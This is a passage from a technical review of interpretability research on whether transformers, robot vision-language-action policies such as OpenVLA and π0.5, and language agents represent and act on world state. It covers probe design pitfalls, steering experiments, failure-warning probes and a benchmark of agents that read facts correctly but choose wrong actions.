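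3. Record its predictions for new histories.
4. Repeat with other random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of histories.

If the model generalises by state, the histories "put" and "put, put, empty, put" should always get the same prediction, and histories with different numbers of cups should often get different ones. The test doesn't depend on how anyone describes the state, so it avoids the choice between "mine" and "black" that affected linear probes for Othello.

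One experiment used moves left and right along a line of five positions, and all the trained models predicted legal moves every time. The transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, and the other recurrent designs also beat the transformer on both measures. In Othello, the transformer did no better than one that had never trained on the game.

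The models tended to group together states that have the same legal next moves. In the drawer example, that would mean confusing no cups with one cup. In Othello, a model fine-tuned to output the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

A transformer trained on the orbits of simulated planets predicted their positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, the formulas that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

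A model that fails this test may still contain the state. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights and may favor whatever feature fits a small dataset most quickly, even if a probe could have read the state from the original activations. The test measures how readily the model reuses the state. This seems to matter in practice, because in Othello, models that scored better on the test also learned new tasks about the board more easily.

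### One state, several vectors

The taxi results show how a probe can read a state well from vectors that the model does not treat as equivalent. A matching function may map many latent states to the same symbolic state, so a probe can give two routes to the same corner the same label even when other parts of their latent states differ and lead to different continuations. In experiments on a small street network, Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of latent states for routes with the same goal and next position. Identical vectors would score 1. The average was 0.22 with ordinary training and 0.38 with their best method, compared with 0.06 or less for unrelated routes.

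A match between a transformer's latent state and a symbolic variable must therefore specify the token, the layer, and the question the model has just processed. "CodeLlama represents the contents of Box 3" may be true at the end of a question about Box 3 and false everywhere else in the text. A monitor that read one fixed vector would miss the contents of most boxes. Measures such as latent rollout consistency assume that the model carries a vector forward, so they suit recurrent world models better than a transformer that can attend to its earlier inputs.

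If an experimenter instead gives the probe the activations at every token, the probe could find the last sentence about each object by itself, so a high score would reveal little about the model. Restricting the probe to a few tokens for each object, as Li, Nye and Andreas did, reduces this risk. An experimenter could also ask the model about each box in turn and probe the last token each time, but this would show what the model computes when asked, which may differ from what it uses when it acts.

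Attention also makes interventions harder to interpret. If an experimenter edits one vector to represent the cup as removed, later tokens can still attend to the earlier sentence saying the cup was put in the box. The edit may then have no effect, even if the model normally uses that vector. In a recurrent network, the same edit would change all the information the network has stored about the cup.

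## Actual, intended and acted-on state in robot policies and language agents

When a robot reaches for a cup, closes its gripper and misses, holding(cup) is false. It would have been true if the action had worked, and the arm may carry on to the drawer as though it were. A latent variable that usually matches holding(cup) could follow any of three values:

- The actual state is what is the case, here an empty gripper.
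- The intended state is what would be the case if the latest completed action had had its normal effect. A planner computes it by applying the rule for "pick up the cup".
- The acted-on state is what the next action depends on. If the robot acts on holding(cup), changing that value in its latent state changes where the arm goes.

### What a failed grasp can separate

The table gives the value of holding(cup) in each sense, just after the gripper closes.

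| What happens | Actual | Intended | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on the cup and the arm moves to the drawer | true | true | true |
| The gripper misses and the arm moves to the drawer anyway | false | true | true |
| The gripper misses and the arm goes back for the cup | false | true | false |

In a successful episode, the actual, intended and acted-on values are the same at every step. A probe fitted only to such episodes therefore gets the same labels whichever of the three the experimenter means, and testing it on more successful episodes can't show which one it found. Other variables, such as whether the robot's fingers have closed or how many steps have passed, fit the labels nearly as well. Othello probes have the same problem if black is always about to move, because "mine" and "black" then label the same discs.

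When a robot tries to grasp a cup and misses, the actual state differs from the intended one. If a probe for whether the robot is holding the cup still outputs false after the miss, it tracks the actual state. If it outputs true, it tracks either the intended state or only the position of the fingers.

The acted-on state is harder to establish because it requires intervening on the policy's latent state as well as observing a failure. An arm that goes on to the drawer after missing the cup may have a latent variable that wrongly marks the cup as held, or its policy may move on whenever the fingers have closed. In the second case, nothing inside the policy corresponds to holding(cup), and "it acted as if it were holding the cup" describes only its behaviour.

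*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for correcting failed grasps, distinguishes two kinds of miss. In a hard empty grasp, the fingers close completely, so the gripper's width reveals the failure. In a soft empty grasp, the hand rises but the object stays where it was, for instance because the fingers have closed on something else. A probe that had learned to read the gripper's width would be right about the first kind but could be wrong about the second.

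### Symbolic states in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues probed OpenVLA for ground atoms using only successful episodes. They took ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and ran the policy until it had succeeded five times on each, which gave 50 episodes. At every frame they saved the activations of all 33 layers (counting the starting vector as layer 0) and the atoms that were true in that frame. They put each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set.

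Lu and colleagues used two linear probes per layer, 66 in total. One probe read the 224 object atoms and the other read the 12 action atoms, which described grasping and where to move next. The object atoms covered relations such as "behind", "left of" and "inside", and whether a container was open or an appliance was on. The researchers expected the object atoms to be easiest to read in early layers and the action atoms in later ones, after the network had combined the image with the instruction.

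Accuracy, averaged over the atoms of each predicate, was above 0.90 in most layers for both kinds of atom and was clearly lower only in layer 0. The expected order did not appear.

These scores are less impressive than they look because Lu and colleagues did not balance the classes. They removed atoms that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, which eliminated two predicates completely, but always answering "false" could still earn a high accuracy on an atom that is rarely true. They report no F1 or balanced accuracy. The lower scores at layer 0 are some evidence that the later activations add information, because a linear probe can use its offset to give a constant answer at any layer.

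Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks lack variety. Apart from two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always picks up one of the bowls and puts it on the plate. They think this made the classification easy and may have hidden a difference between the layers. It also makes shortcuts possible, because a probe that could detect which task was running and how far along it was could infer many of the atoms without detecting any relation between objects.

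Without failures, the result for grasped(bowl) can't distinguish a bowl in the gripper from a completed attempt to pick one up. The atom should-move-towards doesn't solve this, because its labels come from the simulated scene and describe what the task requires next, not what the robot intends. In the labelled example, the atom switches from the bowl to the plate once the robot has the bowl. After a miss, the task would still require the bowl, even if the arm were already moving to the plate.

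### From probe outputs to DIARC's beliefs

Lu and colleagues connected OpenVLA to DIARC, a rule-based cognitive architecture that keeps an explicit list of beliefs.

1. A person selects a command in DIARC's interface, and DIARC sends it to OpenVLA.
2. OpenVLA receives the current camera image and outputs seven numbers that move the arm and gripper.
3. Two probes, each attached to the layer where its kind of atom was easiest to read, turn the activations into zeros and ones.
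4. DIARC updates its beliefs to match, so a 1 for grasped(bowl) becomes the belief that the robot has grasped the bowl.

The interface shows the camera image next to the atoms and highlights those that have just changed. After the task, a person can move a slider back through the episode to compare the images with the atoms. The demonstrated system only monitors the robot. DIARC does not yet step in when beliefs contradict each other, which Lu and colleagues leave to future work.

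Even then, checking for contradictions would not expose a probe that follows the intended state. After a missed grasp, that probe would indicate that the robot has grasped the bowl and that the bowl is no longer on the table. These two atoms don't contradict each other, because both describe the result of a successful grasp, so DIARC would end up with consistent but false beliefs. Detecting the error would require a second source of information, such as the width of the gripper.

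### Robot positions and motor commands

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), another probing study, at first seemed to contradict these results. It compared OpenVLA, which produces actions as tokens, like words in a sentence, with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that uses a separate action network to produce continuous movements. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Buurmeijer and colleagues stated that action-relevant features were poorly linearly separable in OpenVLA, but that probes could recover them accurately in π0.5.

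The current version of the paper no longer draws this contrast. It covers four models and reports that linear probes find information about the robot's state and actions in both types of architecture. States were generally easier to read than actions, and π0.5 had the highest average R² on both datasets used to compare it with other models.

Even the original claim was compatible with what Lu and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things.

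| | Lu and colleagues | Buurmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | relations between objects, what the robot has grasped, what it should approach | the robot's own position, rotation and gripper, and its motor commands |
| OpenVLA's data | 50 successful episodes of ten similar simulated tasks | BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots |
| Main score | accuracy | R² for continuous values |

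A policy's activations could easily encode that a bowl is to the left of a plate without encoding the wrist's next rotation linearly. The wrist score also depends on how the latent state is defined. Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, which could obscure a command encoded in only a few of them.

The original difference between the two models could have come from the data rather than the architecture, because OpenVLA's results came only from BridgeData V2, whereas π0.5's came from LIBERO and DROID, another set of real-robot recordings. Some VLAs also receive the robot's joint positions as input, so reading those positions from the activations may show only that the network has passed them along.

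Buurmeijer and colleagues also steered π0.5's gripper and height by shifting its activations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues had already steered OpenVLA's movements with directions for properties such as speed (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). These experiments show that the policies act on variables close to their motor output, but don't show that they act on a fact about the scene, such as whether the drawer is open.

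### Instructions that are readable but change little

The intended state depends on what someone has told the robot to do. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tested whether a change of instruction reaches the robot's movements. They kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the words, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". For the two resulting actions a and a′, they computed

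D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′)/σ‖,

where σ is the usual spread of each of the action's seven numbers. An action counted as sensitive to the change if D was larger than 95% of the differences that mere rewording produced. An instruction that mattered no more than its wording would therefore score about 5%.

OpenVLA scored 6.8% on 600 tests that changed the named object. It scored 7.7% when the instruction identified the object by its position relative to another one. Octo, a smaller policy, scored 42.7% and 37.5% on the same tests, so the measure can detect a response.

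OpenVLA's activations contained information about the target even when its actions did not respond to the instruction. Jin, Liang and Shen fitted linear probes to these activations for the instructions that used positions. The target decoded by the probes changed with the instruction in every case, but the action changed in only 9.4%. They repeated the test on cases in which neither the words alone nor a mismatched image was enough to find the target. The decoded target again changed in every case, and the action changed in 6.0%, so the probes were not just picking up a word from the instruction.

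The result was similar for objects in clearly different directions, and short runs of the policy also supported it. These checks matter because the scores concern a single action, and if the bowl and the ramekin are both to the left of the hand, moving left is a sensible start for either. Jin, Liang and Shen claim only that the target can be read. Copying activations between runs had little effect on the action, so they don't identify where the information gets lost.

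An action can also match an instruction without depending on it. In about half of 600 examples, the arm moved towards the correct object, perhaps only because that object was the most likely target in the scene. A monitor that compared the decoded target with the arm's direction would report a match, even though a different instruction would have produced nearly the same movement.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied the same gap across several models, and their conclusion also changed between versions. In the abstract listed for ICLR 2026, which covers three models and more than 25,000 episodes, they reported that the models' activations distinguished prompts with 99.3% accuracy, but that the models succeeded about as often with an empty prompt. They concluded that the language pathway was "read but not used".

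The current version covers six models and over 420,000 episodes, and its results are less clear-cut. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with none. What to do is largely clear from the scene in the "object" tasks, but not in the "goal" tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions.

| Model and tasks | Correct instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
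| OpenVLA-OFT, object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5, object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |

These policies clearly use the instruction when the scene leaves the task open, but they may not use its full meaning. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. The words may serve mainly as a cue for selecting a familiar task, so that adding "not" makes little difference.

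Removing an instruction is also a different test from replacing it. A policy might need some instruction to start the right movement but respond only weakly when the instruction names a different object. The policy may therefore act on a readable instruction in one test and not in the other, so a claim that a policy "uses language" needs to specify which change to the instruction would show it.

### Reaching for the wrong place

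Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for the position of an object, which is part of the actual state. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO tasks with altered layouts, camera angles, lighting and starting positions. A nonlinear probe on the image tokens at layer 8 predicted where the relevant objects were. In 300 episodes with altered layouts, the researchers compared the probe's estimate with where the gripper first closed. The table shows how far each was from the target object.

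| Episodes | Probe's estimate | Place where the gripper closed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

(The paper's text gives 12.4 cm instead of 10.4 cm for the probe in failed episodes.)

The arm missed the target by far more than the probe did, so the latent state contained better information about the target than the action reflected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy's spatial representation is intact and that the policy fails to convert it into the right movement. The claim that the representation is intact seems too strong, because the probe's error tripled in failed episodes, and an estimate that is 10 centimetres off could itself make a robot miss a bowl. The altered scenes may have harmed both the representation and the movement, but the movement more.

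Probe accuracy also depends on which tokens are probed. At layer 8, the R² for position was 0.968 from the image tokens, arranged as a coarse grid, but 0.815 from the last input token. Position information could be abundant in the image tokens and only partly reach the policy's output. Nobody intervened on these representations, so the experiment doesn't show which of them, if any, the arm depends on.

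ProbeAct uses the decoded positions together with the gripper's width and the hand's movement to detect a failed grasp. After a first failure, it pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same area, it keeps the hand out of that area. It alters the policy's actions but not its activations.

ProbeAct raised overall success from 69.6% to 74.1%. In one group of 2,591 tasks, it completed 151 that the unmodified policy had failed, but the reported totals imply that another 73 succeeded only without it. Zhang and colleagues do not compare ProbeAct with a version that retries without the probe, so it is unclear how much the decoded positions contributed.

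Grant and colleagues made the state π0.5 acted on differ from the actual state. They recorded its activations during one task, then overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, step by step, during another. In simulation, its movements matched the recorded task rather than the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near ties. For two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures were 52.1% and 57.0%.

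They then repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on nothing or, if another block was there, picked up that block. Without the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

Grant and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the activations encode a path to fixed coordinates rather than an idea such as "pick up the block". That is a reasonable description of the activations they copied, but those came from the end of π0.5's 18-layer action network and covered every position from which it computes its movements. Hardly any later computation could have used the camera image. Replaying the recorded motor commands would also have sent the arm to the old position. The result therefore provides little evidence about earlier layers, where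 the policy must have used the object's current position to find it in the unmodified runs.

### Warnings before a failure

Some researchers train a probe to predict that the robot is about to fail, rather than to predict individual state variables. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. They fitted linear probes to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones.

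Within failed episodes, the probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.972, so it nearly always scored a step just before the failure higher than an earlier one. A measure based on how much the policy's actions varied under small changes to the image did no better than chance (0.496).

Mahato and Ren call this retrospective separability rather than prediction, because the fitting and testing episodes started from the same simulated scenes. Elapsed time could also explain part of the score. If no event such as a drop marked the failure, the researchers counted the end of the allotted time as the moment of failure, so a probe could identify that moment just from how long the episode had lasted.

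When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. With a threshold set on unaltered images, the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered episode. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 unaltered episodes in the main test, but an operator couldn't stop the robot that often.

A general warning also doesn't identify what has gone wrong. *ProbeAct* needs the cup's location to treat a missed grasp differently from a drop. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a probe that predicts both the type of failure and its probability. In one simulated run, the instruction was to put a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer, and the probe raised an alarm before the robot put it in the right compartment.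 In a run with a real robot, the probe predicted that the gripper was about to miss a mushroom. The system paused the policy, let another model correct the arm's path, and then resumed the policy. These proof-of-concept demonstrations show that such a correction is possible, but not how often it would work.

### Asking a language agent about its surroundings

The same gap between state and action can appear in agents that work with text. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied it in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* without looking at activations. They gave each system a goal, the history of an agent's actions and observations, and a list of possible next actions. The situations included household tasks from the text-based simulator ALFWorld, other text games and customer-service cases. Most of the systems were "System One" models, which choose one of the listed actions in a single pass and generate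 no text.

In each of 19,663 situations, the systems chose an action and answered factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked. They answered each question without seeing their other answers. The six most accurate systems made 73% to 85% of their wrong action choices in situations where they answered every factual question correctly.

For comparison with these percentages, the table shows three of the six models: JEV (a commercial System One model), Gemma-4-31B (an open language model) and GPT-6.1 (a reasoning model included for reference).

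| | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations with every fact right | 83.3% | 88.8% | 94.3% |
| Wrong actions that followed correct facts | 73.1% | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| Error rate when every fact was right | 20.8% | 17.2% | 10.5% |
| Error rate when some fact was wrong | 38.1% | 32.2% | 29.9% |

JEV usually gets the facts right, so 83.3% of its errors would follow correct facts even if misreading had no connection with bad choices. The real share is lower, and all three systems made errors much more often when they had misread something. Misreading is therefore linked to bad choices, but it leaves a substantial number of errors unexplained. Those errors are not random, because on 141 of the situations all 14 of the competent fast systems chose wrongly with every fact right, whereas chance would predict no such overlap.

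A wrong action after correct answers may also mean that the questions left something out. Suppose an agent has to put away a cup, and the only questions are whether it is holding the cup and whether its last action worked. Both answers can be "yes" whether the drawer is open or shut, but the right action is to put the cup in if the drawer is open and to open it if not. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore define a test for the questions. Let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. For a group S of situations that share the same correct answers, the questions are sufficient if

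⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S,

which means that at least one action is correct in every situation in the group.

They generated new situations that met this condition. Some models answered every question correctly and chose perfectly when given only a list of the facts. When the same models had to work from the agent's history, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. Giving them their own answers recovered 15 to 28 points, and a program that computed the action from those answers was right in 96% to 100% of cases. For these situations, the fault lies in combining the facts into a choice.

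The term "probe" is used both for questions put to a model and for probes on its activations. A question is a new input, and the model may work out the answer only because it was asked, as CodeLlama did with the contents of a box. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the fact was in the activations when the model chose its action. The weakness of a probe on activations is that it can find a fact the model could not report. Li, Krishnan and Padman describe their results as evidence about behaviour and make no claim about the models' internal computation.

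On the household tasks, adding any one group of correct facts about the current situation to JEV's input raised the accuracy of its choices by at most 5 points, while adding the next sub-goal raised it by 16. JEV's errors there seem to come more from failing to work out which state to bring about next than from misjudging the current state of the house.
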